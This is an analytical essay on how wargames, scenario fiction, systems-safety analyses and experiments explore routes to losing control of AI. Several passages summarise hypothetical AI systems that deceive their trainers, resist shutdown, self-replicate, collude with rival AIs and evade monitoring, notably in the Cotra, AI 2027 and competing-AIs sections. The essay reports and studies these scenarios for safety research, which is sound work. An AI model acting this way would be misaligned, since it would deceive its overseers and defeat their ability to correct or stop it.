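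RAND wrote both briefings in advance, so the committee's first decision doesn't change the second crisis. A group that had advised mobilising against China would learn a week later that it had blamed the wrong party. It would not learn how China had reacted to the mobilisation, because nobody plays China. The fixed script makes the four runs easier to compare, but participants decide only what to recommend and can only imagine the consequences.

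### Who took part and what they asked for

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of current or former officials. The officials came from the intelligence agencies and several departments, including State, Treasury and Commerce, and some of the former officials had been deputy secretaries. RAND mixed people who knew the technology with people who were merely interested in it, since both would probably be in the room in a real crisis.

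A notetaker at each run recorded the questions participants struggled with and the capabilities and plans they wanted, including any that the discussion only implied they would find useful. RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then compared the notes and picked out the judgements that decisions had depended on. This is a reasonable way to collect ideas from a conversation, but it gives the analysts a lot of freedom to decide what the conversation implied. Smith and colleagues do not describe a separate reading of the notes by anyone who had not attended the sessions.

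All four groups argued about who had launched the attack, because the answer determined whether they wanted to confront China or work with it, and a government can hardly do both at once. If China had launched it, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, participants wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If an AI agent had acted alone, participants needed China's help to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

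Participants wanted to know who had attacked them, which is unsurprising because the organisers had withheld that information. The conflict between the responses is the more useful result, because a wrong guess about the attacker in the first week could rule out the right response in the second. Participants also listed measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots.

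Participants also wanted the government to be able to capture a copy of a hostile AI system and study it quickly, to learn whose it was, whether the attack was an accident, and how to fight it. They weren't sure who would do this work, because most people with the necessary skills are at private companies. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a different RAND exercise, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, while an American company claims to have built it already. Girven reports that participants there also needed rapid analysis of threats from AI, so the finding does not depend on the details of Robot Insurgency. It may still depend on the format, since RAND designed the whole series to identify missing capabilities.

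Every group wanted to switch off infected machines but doubted that the government could. Participants didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to disconnect them safely, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, in case a compromised machine didn't respond to instructions. In one run, participants noticed that, to respond, they would have to coordinate with companies and foreign governments over networks that the AI had probably compromised.

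Participants thought the United States had no plan for such a crisis. Many thought the agents had spread so far by the second turn that an effective response might be almost impossible, and that a plan therefore had to exist before the crisis. Participants brainstormed ways to attack the agents, from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

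These findings are participants' beliefs, which someone with access to the government's actual plans would have to check. A former deputy secretary who says the government has no such plan is a better source than a junior analyst who says so, but Smith and colleagues combine the runs and seldom report who held which opinion. They also propose letting future groups trace the attack quickly. This would be a better test than asking people what they want, because a committee might identify the attacker within an hour and still not know what to do.

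### Players who build the AI

Intelligence Rising is a game in which AI advances because players choose to advance it. Two of the four teams represent the governments of the United States and China, and the other two represent technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team can take only two policy actions per turn, so it has to ignore most of the problems it faces. Teams describe these actions in their own words. Each team also chooses where to direct its research effort on a technology tree, a chart of which advances lead to which others.

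Teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have chosen, and they can keep some choices secret. For example, a company may sign a treaty promising not to advance AI until safety research is complete, then carry on in secret. Its rivals may not know unless they spy on it. Once every team has chosen, the facilitator works out all the results together. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power, which help determine whether its actions succeed.

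The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it must roll dice to find out whether it is safe. If it is not, the story ends badly, and this is the main way the game can end with AI out of control. Players can reduce the danger by researching safety first, but that takes effort they could spend on getting ahead.

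*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total. Most had eight to 12 players, though games at conferences had up to 60. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

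The evidence consists mainly of the facilitators' recollections. They were supposed to fill in a form after each game but did so for only 17 of the 43. A fourth author used the forms to prepare notes to refresh their memories. Each of the three facilitators then made a list of recurring patterns, and together they sorted the lists into groups. For most patterns, they say that something happened "often" or "in quite a few games", without giving a number.

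Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events, and teams sometimes lost their lead this way just before the end. Companies told governments that safety was important but neglected it in private. Governments usually reacted to problems that the previous generation of AI had caused. Players on the Chinese company's team tended to sit and plan with the Chinese government's team, although nobody had told them to. When the United States and China agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, at least one team usually cheated.

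The pattern most relevant to loss of control is that no team ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game and many players were worried about AI safety in real life. Games went better when players paused earlier, before they had built AGI, and used the time to verify that their systems were safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such caution may be less realistic.

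Facilitators also noticed that fear of a rival could make an unsafe deployment more likely. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the side that was ahead to stop it from deploying first. Players lost data centres and some of their safety research in the fighting, which also gave them a strong reason to deploy quickly. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement, made well in advance, that whoever builds the technology first will leave other states their autonomy.

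Some of these patterns were built into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed it so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so their observation that governments usually fall behind partly reflects that design. The Chinese players' decision to sit together was their own, because the rules gave them a separate government and company and let them choose how closely to cooperate. Even so, they may have been acting out what they had read about China.

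Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. The facilitators designed the game, ran it and helped write the paper, and they exchanged lessons throughout, so their three accounts aren't independent. The facilitators also ruled differently from one another on important matters, including how safe an advanced AI system was. The game included start-ups only as occasional shocks, although they were developing some of the most important AI systems at the time.

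Players were mostly young, educated and fairly wealthy people from Europe and North America. Eight games were remote, and all the others took place in those regions except one in Singapore. Facilitators report that players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. This is better evidence of how Western players imagine China than of what China would do.

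### Scripted and emergent loss of control

Robot Insurgency begins after the AI agents have escaped, so players can't discover how it happened, such as whether the developer was careless or somebody stole the agents. An official may still find out that she doesn't know which machines to switch off, which is worth knowing however the agents escaped. RAND sometimes asks groups to work backwards and say what could have prevented the crisis. To answer, they have to invent the cause, just as someone writing a scenario alone would.

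A scenario written in advance can also leave players with no useful response. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office on 26 March 2025. About 30 people, including intelligence officials and AI researchers, discussed several futures that the organisers had already written. One featured a rogue superintelligence. In that scenario, it is most likely too late to stop such a system once it can outthink humanity.

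A group that accepts this premise can't find out which emergency measures would work, because the organisers have already decided that probably none would. The remaining option is to prevent anyone from building such a system, which is Cass-Beggs and da Mota's main recommendation for this scenario. They also suggest preparing kill switches and backup systems that don't depend on computers. These may be good ideas, but discussing an AI that is assumed to be almost unstoppable can't show whether a kill switch would stop it.

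One advantage of CIGI's format is that participants considered several futures in one day, so the organisers could compare the policies each would need. Cass-Beggs and da Mota separate policies that would help in most of the futures, such as monitoring AI incidents, from those that matter mainly in one. RAND's participants could find measures that made sense whoever had launched the attack, but they considered only one attack.

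If players bring about a loss of control, they can review their decisions to look for the cause. Suppose a company in Intelligence Rising deploys an unsafe system. The facilitator can ask why the company skipped the safety research, and its players may answer that a rival had just stolen their model and would otherwise have deployed first. Their answer may reveal an incentive nobody had considered.

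The game is much weaker evidence about what happens after deployment. The players chose to deploy, but dice determined whether the AI was safe, under rules set by the designers and facilitators. At most, the game can help explain why a company would release a system it had not checked properly. The players' behaviour has no bearing on whether such a system would then escape human control, which is a technical question.

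The rules of a game can also influence whether teams deploy an AI. Teams have victory conditions and often reach the most advanced AI on the final turn, when they can no longer benefit from waiting. A real company that postponed a release by six months would still exist afterwards. The designers could test how much this matters by running some games in which players don't know which turn is the last. If teams then began to wait, knowing when the game would end would partly explain why teams deployed in earlier games.

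Organisers can avoid some of these problems by having fewer fixed rules, but then more depends on the facilitator. The AI Futures Project's exercise, which the team also used while drafting *AI 2027*, works this way. In a LessWrong discussion of *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, one player said that the exercise took more than six hours. The player wanted to trust that the simulation would respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt that it was limited by how quickly the game master could make decisions. The player had learned about as much from a similar game that took an hour and a half.

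In one of the team's games, for example, the rival governments might not have trusted the lie detector enough to sign their treaty if the person running the game had ruled that it was wrong a tenth of the time. Recording such rulings alongside the players' moves would let an outsider see which parts of the story came from the players.

### Players and the people they represent

The main argument for role-play is that people behave more realistically when they have something to gain or lose. Someone writing alone can easily have a chief executive act responsibly, but a player competing against rivals in the same room may find that harder. The deployment pattern in Intelligence Rising supports this argument. Players who cared about AI safety took a risk that many of them would presumably have advised a real company against, so their role seems to have affected their decisions.

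Players' choices may reflect the incentives of a game. Nobody loses their job, goes to prison or dies if the dice come up badly, so players may take risks that a real executive would avoid. They may also be more cautious or cooperative than a real executive, because they have no shareholders who could replace them. Unless researchers know which effect is stronger, they can't correct for both by assuming that real people would be somewhat more careful than the players.

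Small teams also make the roles less authentic. *AgentBnB* (2025), a paper about cybersecurity training, lists "role dilution" among the weaknesses of tabletop exercises because participants often have to be the technical lead, the lawyer and the executive at once. In Intelligence Rising, two or three people typically represent an entire government or company. They can agree on a plan in a few minutes because nobody plays a separate finance ministry that could refuse the money. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

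RAND partly answers the objection by inviting people who have done the job. Their experience is more useful for judging what a department can do, such as whether it could order a company to shut down its robots, than for predicting what a president would choose with 26 people dead and the next attack possibly hours away. The differences between the groups also allow a rough comparison. The third group had nine junior analysts and the fourth had only officials, yet both doubted that the government could carry out a widespread shutdown. The difficulty may be obvious to anyone who thinks about it for an hour, or the briefing may have led both groups to that conclusion.

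Some exercises use roles mainly to help people notice things. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot workshop in which participants changed roles over three sessions. Violet teaming looks for a technology's weaknesses and ways to fix them, and also considers how people and institutions would use it. The workshop was about biosurveillance, the monitoring of people and the environment for dangerous microbes, and did not address loss of control over AI.

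Groups of four or five experts first acted as advisers to the Department of Defense and proposed an AI tool that would improve this monitoring. They then played well-funded attackers deciding whether the tool would help them cause harm. Finally, they played officials who had to deploy the tool despite the problems they had just found.

Participants playing attackers found that this particular AI tool would only make designing pathogens slower and more complicated, although many people had feared that AI tools for biology would help attackers do it. They saw more promise in feeding the monitoring system false data, since a wave of false alarms could draw attention away from a real attack. When the participants switched to playing officials, one group proposed that staff phone the laboratory to confirm any alarming result. Batalis and colleagues think participants discussed the weaknesses more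 openly because they knew they would have a chance to fix them.

The workshop was a single pilot with no comparison group, so it can't show that changing roles worked better than an ordinary discussion. But its results don't depend on how realistically the biologists played terrorists, because a security engineer can test whether someone could insert false results into the monitoring system. By contrast, a prediction that companies would deploy AI they hadn't checked depends on whether players choose as executives would. Experiments comparing role-players' decisions with those made in real conflicts provide only indirect evidence about that.

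## Which routes to loss of control stories find and which they miss

Players and writers explore only the situations that somebody gives them. RAND's players spent two hours on a sudden attack, so they had no reason to discuss a ministry whose staff slowly forget how to work without AI. Collections of scenarios have the same limitation. Fifty stories may describe fifty routes to loss of control, or the same three with different names and dates, and nobody has a complete list of routes to compare them with. Researchers can still look for gaps by sorting the stories by plot or comparing them with the results of methods that don't begin with a story.

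### Seizure, competition and gradual loss

In the most familiar plot, one AI system takes power from people. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-4 and its successor deceive the company that built them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises several arguments that lead to this plot, including one that the researcher Ajeya Cotra made in 2022. In Cotra's account, a model learns enough about its own situation to work out what its trainers will reward. It behaves well during training so that they trust and release it, and later seizes power so that it can decide its own rewards. The plot is fairly easy to write because it has a culprit and a turning point. It also suggests where to look for safeguards, such as better tests before release.

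In other stories, several AI systems compete. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two assumptions of *AI 2027*: OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists when people move to shut it down. Agent-4 lets Chinese spies steal a copy of itself, and in China the copy secretly joins forces with the leading Chinese model, which is also misaligned. After the American president orders Agent-4 shut down, it spreads copies of itself online and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen countries start using it.

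The two misaligned systems gain influence over several countries' weapons but estimate only a 10% chance that a takeover would succeed, so they negotiate with Elara-3, a rival company's AI that does serve the United States. The three agree to divide outer space, with a quarter going to Elara-3 on behalf of the United States and its allies. They design another AI to enforce the bargain and present it to the world as the enforcer of an arms-control treaty. Humanity survives and prospers, but it permanently loses three-quarters of space under a deal that most governments never knew about.

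Kokotajlo commented that he hadn't carefully considered before how two misaligned AIs might cooperate in these circumstances. He also conceded that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which is close to the objection Wei Dai had made in 2025. His first comment is useful evidence that changing an assumption can reveal a new route, because he had spent years on such stories. The story is weaker evidence about the effects of competition, because the writer also made alignment slightly easier, the American government more competent and AI persuasion more important, so a reader can't tell which change produced the outcome.

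In the slower plots, people lose control without anyone having to seize it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described one in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes it easier to achieve what people can measure than what they want. Police forces might reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and investors might grow richer on paper while losing real control over their resources. As AI systems pursue such measures more effectively, people find it harder to correct them and eventually can't steer society at all. The second half of the essay describes a more sudden loss of control, in which training happens to produce systems that seek influence, and a crisis such as a war or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures from which people can't recover.

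*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, suggests why nobody might stop the slow process. Economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Once AI can fill these roles, a government has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Changes in one area speed up changes in another. For instance, companies that no longer need many workers can use their profits to influence the law, and new laws can make it easier to replace the remaining workers.

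A reliable off switch would help more in some of these plots than in others. It might save the people in Cotra's account if they used it early enough. In plots where AIs compete, switching off a system in one country achieves little if a dozen other countries are running copies. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, every system might have a working switch and obey every instruction, but no company or government could use the switch without doing itself too much harm.

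The slow plots also give a writer less to work with. Both texts are mainly arguments, with no characters to follow from month to month. Much of what happens is people not doing things, such as not training a successor or not bothering to vote. The vignette about the electricity company shows that a writer can make a concrete story from this, but even there nobody noticed what was happening until a freezing January and a blackout.

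### What a review of 130 works kept

Stix and colleagues offer a partial picture of the scenarios experts have written down. They reviewed 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies that discussed the implications of future AI progress, and applied three filters:

- The work had to contain a scenario. This could be a detailed narrative of the events leading to an outcome, or an abstract but highly detailed argument about how an AI system could cause it.
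- The scenario had to fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, which came from the European Code of Practice, a bill in the US Senate, the international report and the Singapore Consensus. Most of the works never used the term themselves.
- The outcome had to be concrete enough for the reviewers to estimate its economic cost.

Forty scenarios passed the first two filters and 12 passed all three. The reviewers found an existing estimate for the same or a very similar disaster for six of the 12, and made their own rough calculations for the other six. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in disrupted infrastructure and two in engineered pandemics. The remaining four involve a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

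To place the scenarios on a chart, Stix and colleagues converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The costliest scenarios, at about $550 trillion, score 100. The least costly, at about $30 billion, still scores 71, despite costing about 18,000 times less. The logarithmic scale lets such different disasters fit on one chart, but makes them look much closer together than they are. Eight of the scenarios fall in the middle degree, bounded loss of control, and the four extinction scenarios fall in the strict degree.

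The reviewers sorted the scenarios by outcome because most had several causes that triggered one another, and they couldn't separate these causes consistently. The two pandemics might therefore have had different causes, and the war and the economic disruption might have started with the same mistake. The review is a reasonable guide to which disasters experts worry about, but it can't show how many routes to loss of control they have found.

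Stix and colleagues found human disempowerment too uncertain to include, probably partly because inclusion required an estimate of economic cost. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the economy may grow throughout, so such an estimate could show a gain. People would lose the ability to decide what the growth is for, and no insurer or ministry publishes an estimate of that loss. Extinction is straightforward to price, and the reviewers acknowledge that this may have inflated its share of the 12.

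This supports the criticism that demanding concreteness can exclude diffuse harms, at least when "concrete" means that someone can put a price on the outcome. In the electricity vignette, a reviewer could estimate the cost of the blackout and the retraining, but the total would leave out the company's dependence on the AI. Demanding that a story be detailed is less of a problem.

The review can't show how much its last filter skewed the results. Someone could count how many of the 28 scenarios that failed it describe a slow loss of influence. If the proportion were much higher than among the 12 that passed, the requirement for a price would be the likely reason. The count might still be too low, because the reviewers may have excluded works on disempowerment before applying that filter.

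### Starting from a diagram of who controls what

The four questions about the engineer and her stop button come from systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method safety engineers use to look for possible accidents. Analysts diagram who controls what, then work out how each act of control could fail. Older methods usually look for a broken part, but STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, even if every component works as designed. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) chose it for this reason in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*.

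*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies STPA to an imaginary AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. The analysis has four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses the company can't accept, such as losing control of its own code, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the agent works faster than anyone can detect and stop a mistake. Turning a hazard around gives a safety rule, in this case that oversight must be faster than the agent.
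2. They draw the control structure. An oversight team and a software engineer can both give the agent orders, and the agent changes the company's code. Arrows pointing down show orders, and arrows pointing up show the information that comes back.
3. They consider four ways each action could be unsafe. Someone could fail to take it, take it when they shouldn't, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it for too long. For example, the oversight team might shut the agent down only after it had done harm.
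4. They use the four questions to look for explanations. The team may have seen the danger but had to wait for approval, or the warning may have sat in a queue.

The analysts listed 22 unsafe actions, and a language model then generated about 250 loss scenarios to explain them. The analysts checked the scenarios and found them far too specific to be useful. A separate copy of the model sorted them into types. The analysts put the number of types at about 30, but their published list has 35. In one type, everyone assumes somebody else is dealing with the problem. In another, the oversight team shuts down a healthy system by mistake, and engineers are slower to comply the next time.

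The reduction from 250 to 35 suggests that a count of stories can overstate how many routes they cover. A hundred vignettes sorted in the same way might turn out to describe only a few. The list of 35 is also incomplete. The analysts call it a set of candidates, warn that the model's help may have skewed it, and say that other analysts would probably draw a different diagram and find different hazards.

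A diagram can also expose gaps that a story would hide. The same analysts used AI companies' published safety documents, and the laws those companies must follow, to write a single description of how a typical company controls its models. They then looked for gaps, such as a safeguard with no person or team responsible for it. In this description, someone has the authority to let staff use a new model before its full audit is complete, but the documents name nobody with the authority to pause or restrict a model if confidence in it falls. The analysts stress that companies may well have such a person and not say so. A scenario writer who needed someone to stop the AI would probably invent a suitable official, and so would not discover that the public documents don't mention one.

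The analysts also used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to look for slow deterioration. They imagined each part of the company working acceptably, but slightly worse than before. Staff grant more exceptions to the agent's restrictions. They delete warnings that have never caught anything. The agent writes more code each month, but the number of human reviewers stays the same. All these changes come from the same pressure to save time, so the safeguards weaken together and the same mistake can get past all of them. The company gradually loses control even though no human or machine in it has bad intentions. But FRAM assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the safeguards, so it would not find Cotra's plot.

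STPA has difficulty with the other two plots, competing AIs and gradual disempowerment. Barrett and colleagues write that their version does not yet fully address several situations, including those with many AI agents and those with no single controller. Competing AIs fall under the first and gradual disempowerment largely under the second, since nobody controls a whole economy even now. The diagram in the coding agent study also covers only the company, and the analysts leave harm to the rest of society to a larger analysis.

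Stories are better at crossing such boundaries. The scenario with competing AIs moves from a race between companies to a treaty between governments, and then to the settlement of space. But its writer followed one chain of events and could leave out any failure that didn't lead to the next scene. An STPA analyst has to consider what happens if each order comes late, whether or not the result would make a good story. Each method can also provide material for the other. For example, a writer could start from the mistaken shutdown and work out what the engineers do a year later, when the alarm is real.

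### Frightening stories and the people who write them

Diagrams and stories both depend on the people who make them. In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Amanda Gefter argues that tales of AI developing a will to survive, taking resources and manipulating people reveal more about humans than about language models. In her first example, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said on television that GPT-4 couldn't solve a CAPTCHA, so it hired a person online to solve it and claimed to have poor eyesight. Gefter calls this account "wildly misleading" and points to the transcripts of the experiment.

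The criticism is strongest where a story depends on the AI having a human motive, such as resentment or a love of power for its own sake. It is weaker against the argument behind many of the plots in which an AI seizes power. An AI with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being shut down, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Uuk and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Turner and colleagues that most reward functions make it optimal for an agent trained by reward to keep its options open. That proof concerns ideal agents, though, and researchers would still have to test whether real models behave this way.

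Gefter's criticism hardly applies to gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require any AI to want anything. If writers do project human villains onto machines, they probably write too many stories about AI seizing power and too few about gradual disempowerment. Audience demand may have the same effect. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that scary stories attract more people than happy ones, and that companies and commentators have learned to take advantage of this. This is a reason to expect a biased collection of stories, but it doesn't make any particular story false.

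Writers also narrow the range of scenarios for practical reasons. Stix and colleagues used the United States as the default location when estimating costs because most scenarios in the literature are set there. The writer of the scenario with competing AIs thought the treaty could just as well have collapsed into a world war, but he chose the version in which it holds partly because it was easier to work out. If other writers do the same, collections will contain fewer chaotic futures than their writers think likely.

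He was also surprised that his story ended much like the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He had tried two other endings and run into problems with both. Because he had borrowed the treaty-enforcing AI from the earlier scenario, he couldn't tell whether the resemblance came from a lack of imagination or from something real about the situation. Both Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were heavily involved in choosing the events. A better test would be to give the opening months to writers who had never read *AI 2027* and see how many arrived at a similar deal.

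### Ways to widen the range

Random prompts are the easiest way to make the stories more varied. A workshop could draw a country, an institution and a year by lot, and a writer who gets a Kenyan pension fund in 2041 can't reuse OpenBrain. But some draws will have no interesting route to loss of control, and writers may contrive one.

Organisers can find gaps in a collection of stories by sorting the stories along fixed dimensions. Suppose they record whether control is lost over days, years or decades, whether a company, a government or everyone loses it, and whether the AI resists. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. If no story covers one of them, such as a government losing control over decades to an AI that doesn't resist, the organisers can ask a writer for it. If the writer thinks the combination is impossible, the explanation is worth recording. Sorting the stories this way can't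 reveal a dimension that the organisers left out.

Authors from varied backgrounds can help with that, especially people who know how a particular institution works. In the scenario with competing AIs, four intensive-care patients die because an AI removed a rarely used safety check from a hospital's medication software, and protests and a new law follow. One reader replied that the public would soon forget such an accident. A hospital pharmacist could say whether a real hospital would catch the missing check, and might know of a failure that worries pharmacists more. People from outside AI may not know what it can do, so organisers would probably need to pair them with people who do.

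Organisers could also estimate how many routes they have missed, using the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose story writers find 20 routes, STPA analysts find 30, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 30 / 10 = 60. The groups have found 40 different routes between them, so about 20 remain. The formula assumes that the groups search independently and that every route is equally easy to find. In practice both groups will find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Someone also has to decide when two routes are the same. Still, a small overlap would be a good reason to keep looking.

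### Turning scenarios into tests of AI models

Researchers can turn a scenario into an experiment by putting an AI model in a simulated version of it and recording what the model does. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, built 20 such scenarios. Some concern an AI that extends its own abilities beyond what people authorised, and others an AI that undermines rival systems, hides a second goal or works with other AIs to get around restrictions. Each scenario has 20 versions that differ only in surface details, which makes 400 test cases. The researchers counted a failure only when a model achieved the harmful objective and another AI that later reviewed a record of the model's actions didn't notice.

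Huang and colleagues tested whether tasks that are easier to run could predict these failures. They used 29 separate tasks to score each model on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and escaping monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. They multiplied because they think loss of control requires all three at once, so a very low score on one keeps the combined score low. Across 13 models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. When they compared individual scenarios instead of averages, the correlation fell to 0.57.

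The result suggests that the cheap tests could help show which models need a closer look. But the researchers used the same three factors to design the tasks and the scenarios, so some agreement is unsurprising. Five of the 13 models also come from one family, Alibaba's Qwen. A stricter check would use scenarios from people who had never seen the framework.

The framework has five kinds of motive, three kinds of capability and five ways of escaping monitoring, which make 75 combinations. Each scenario uses one combination, so the 400 cases cover at most 20. None of the 75 describes people gradually losing influence to obedient systems, because every combination includes a misaligned motive.

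How much such experiments can establish depends on whether they measure what they claim to. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, persuasion and autonomous replication (an AI making and maintaining copies of itself). Three reviewers separately judged whether each study measured the property, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A study they rated insufficient on any question could provide only "speculative" evidence.

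The reviewers concluded that loss of control was "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence and doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, though the reviewers questioned whether models were pursuing a goal or imitating patterns under artificial instructions. The two studies of autonomous replication pointed in opposite directions. The evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about themselves and their circumstances, but more generous scoring could have reversed that finding.

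None of the 19 studies did well on whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. Newer studies may do better, since the search ended in August 2025 and covered models released by the middle of that year. But Uuk and colleagues think there may be a limit to how well studies can do this for the most dangerous abilities. The most realistic way to find out whether an AI could survive on computers outside its developer's control would be to let it try, and no responsible laboratory would do that. They recommend more realistic test environments and better reporting of incidents, but warn that people might not detect the worst incidents in time.

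Uuk and colleagues also left out passive loss of control. Testing a model would reveal little about this route, because the model may be doing exactly what people asked, so the evidence would have to come from the organisations that use it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* suggests figures that auditors could collect at AI companies, such as how much code the agents write for each human reviewer and how many exceptions to the restrictions have built up. A hospital or a ministry could keep similar records, including how many of its staff have done the work without AI in the past year.

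## Experiments on whether stories help people foresee harm

A collection of scenarios shows what its writers thought of, but not whether they would have thought of it without writing stories. To find out, researchers have to give similar people the same task with and without a story and compare the results. They also have to decide what to measure, since one group could name more harms without naming any new ones, or name unusual harms that could never happen. The closest experiments concern healthcare apps, the news, a plan for an epidemic and disputes between people, and none tested scenarios about losing control of AI.

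### Reading stories about healthcare AI

The most direct test is reported in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 45 people with some interest or coursework in AI ethics, mostly from computing and related fields, and randomly assigned 15 to each of three groups. After a tutorial, everyone described at least two good and two bad uses of an AI system. The first group went straight to this task. The second group first read two very short stories about one healthcare AI system, such as an app that estimates carbohydrates from photos of meals. The system helped people in one story and harmed them in the other. The third group spent about 15 minutes discussing such stories with experts simulated by a language model.

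Two people then sorted the harms into types from an existing list. The totals below come from adding up their counts.

| Group | Harms named | Types of harm | Share in the three commonest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 62 | 7 | 79% |
| Stories only | 69 | 10 | 61% |
| Stories and discussion | 68 | 17 | 43% |

Participants who had stories named only slightly more harms, about 4.5 each compared with 4.1, but those harms were much more varied. In all three groups, the most common types were worse health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and violations of privacy. The paper's abstract attributes the 79% figure to privacy and well-being alone, but those two types make up only 55%.

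Zhao and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a group's harms that belong to type i. The score rises when a group mentions more types or spreads its answers more evenly among them. It was 2.33 without a story, 2.93 with stories and 3.70 with stories and discussion. Groups would get these scores by spreading their answers evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 types.

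Some of this variety depends on very few answers. Seven types appeared only in the discussion group, but they account for 15 of its 68 harms, and three of those types contain only one harm each. The two people who sorted the harms agreed only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another pair might have put several of the unusual harms into familiar types.

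Zhao and colleagues report highly significant differences between the groups, but their test can't support that. Each group had only 15 people, and the researchers drew repeated random samples from the answers they already had, then ran a t-test on the results. Even a small difference looks certain with enough of these samples, and researchers can draw as many as they like.

Participants may also have repeated harms they had just been told about rather than foreseen them. A language model had written the stories from instructions that asked for problems such as bias and neglect of people's cultural background. Zhao and colleagues also ran the study on 150 simulated participants. Those in the first two groups named no cultural harms, while those in the third, whose materials included a debate about risks such as cultural bias, named 34. This suggests that the simulated participants repeated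 ideas from their materials, and real participants may have done the same.

The study had no fourth group that read the same harms as a plain list, so the story groups' more varied answers may have come from the extra information rather than the story form. The story groups also saw five more tutorial slides and had longer sessions.

Zhao and colleagues deliberately did not rate whether the harms were correct, serious or useful to know about. This matters because some of the harms in their examples are real problems but would not come from a healthcare app. One participant in the story groups warned about recruitment software that discriminates against women, and another about sexual deepfakes.

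### Stories by news readers, journalists and developers

Participants in scenario workshops write stories, and writing may affect their thinking differently from reading. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked people living in the European Union to write about 300 words of fiction on how generative AI could harm the news environment within five years. They collected 156 stories, 52 each from news consumers, technology developers and "content creators" such as journalists and copywriters. They discarded 20 off-topic stories and 17 that they suspected a language model had written, leaving 119.

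The researchers sorted the harms in these stories into ten themes. Fake news, job losses and inaccurate reporting came up in all three groups. News consumers wrote more about effects on well-being, developers were the most likely to mention hacking, and content creators described the decline of journalism in the most detail.

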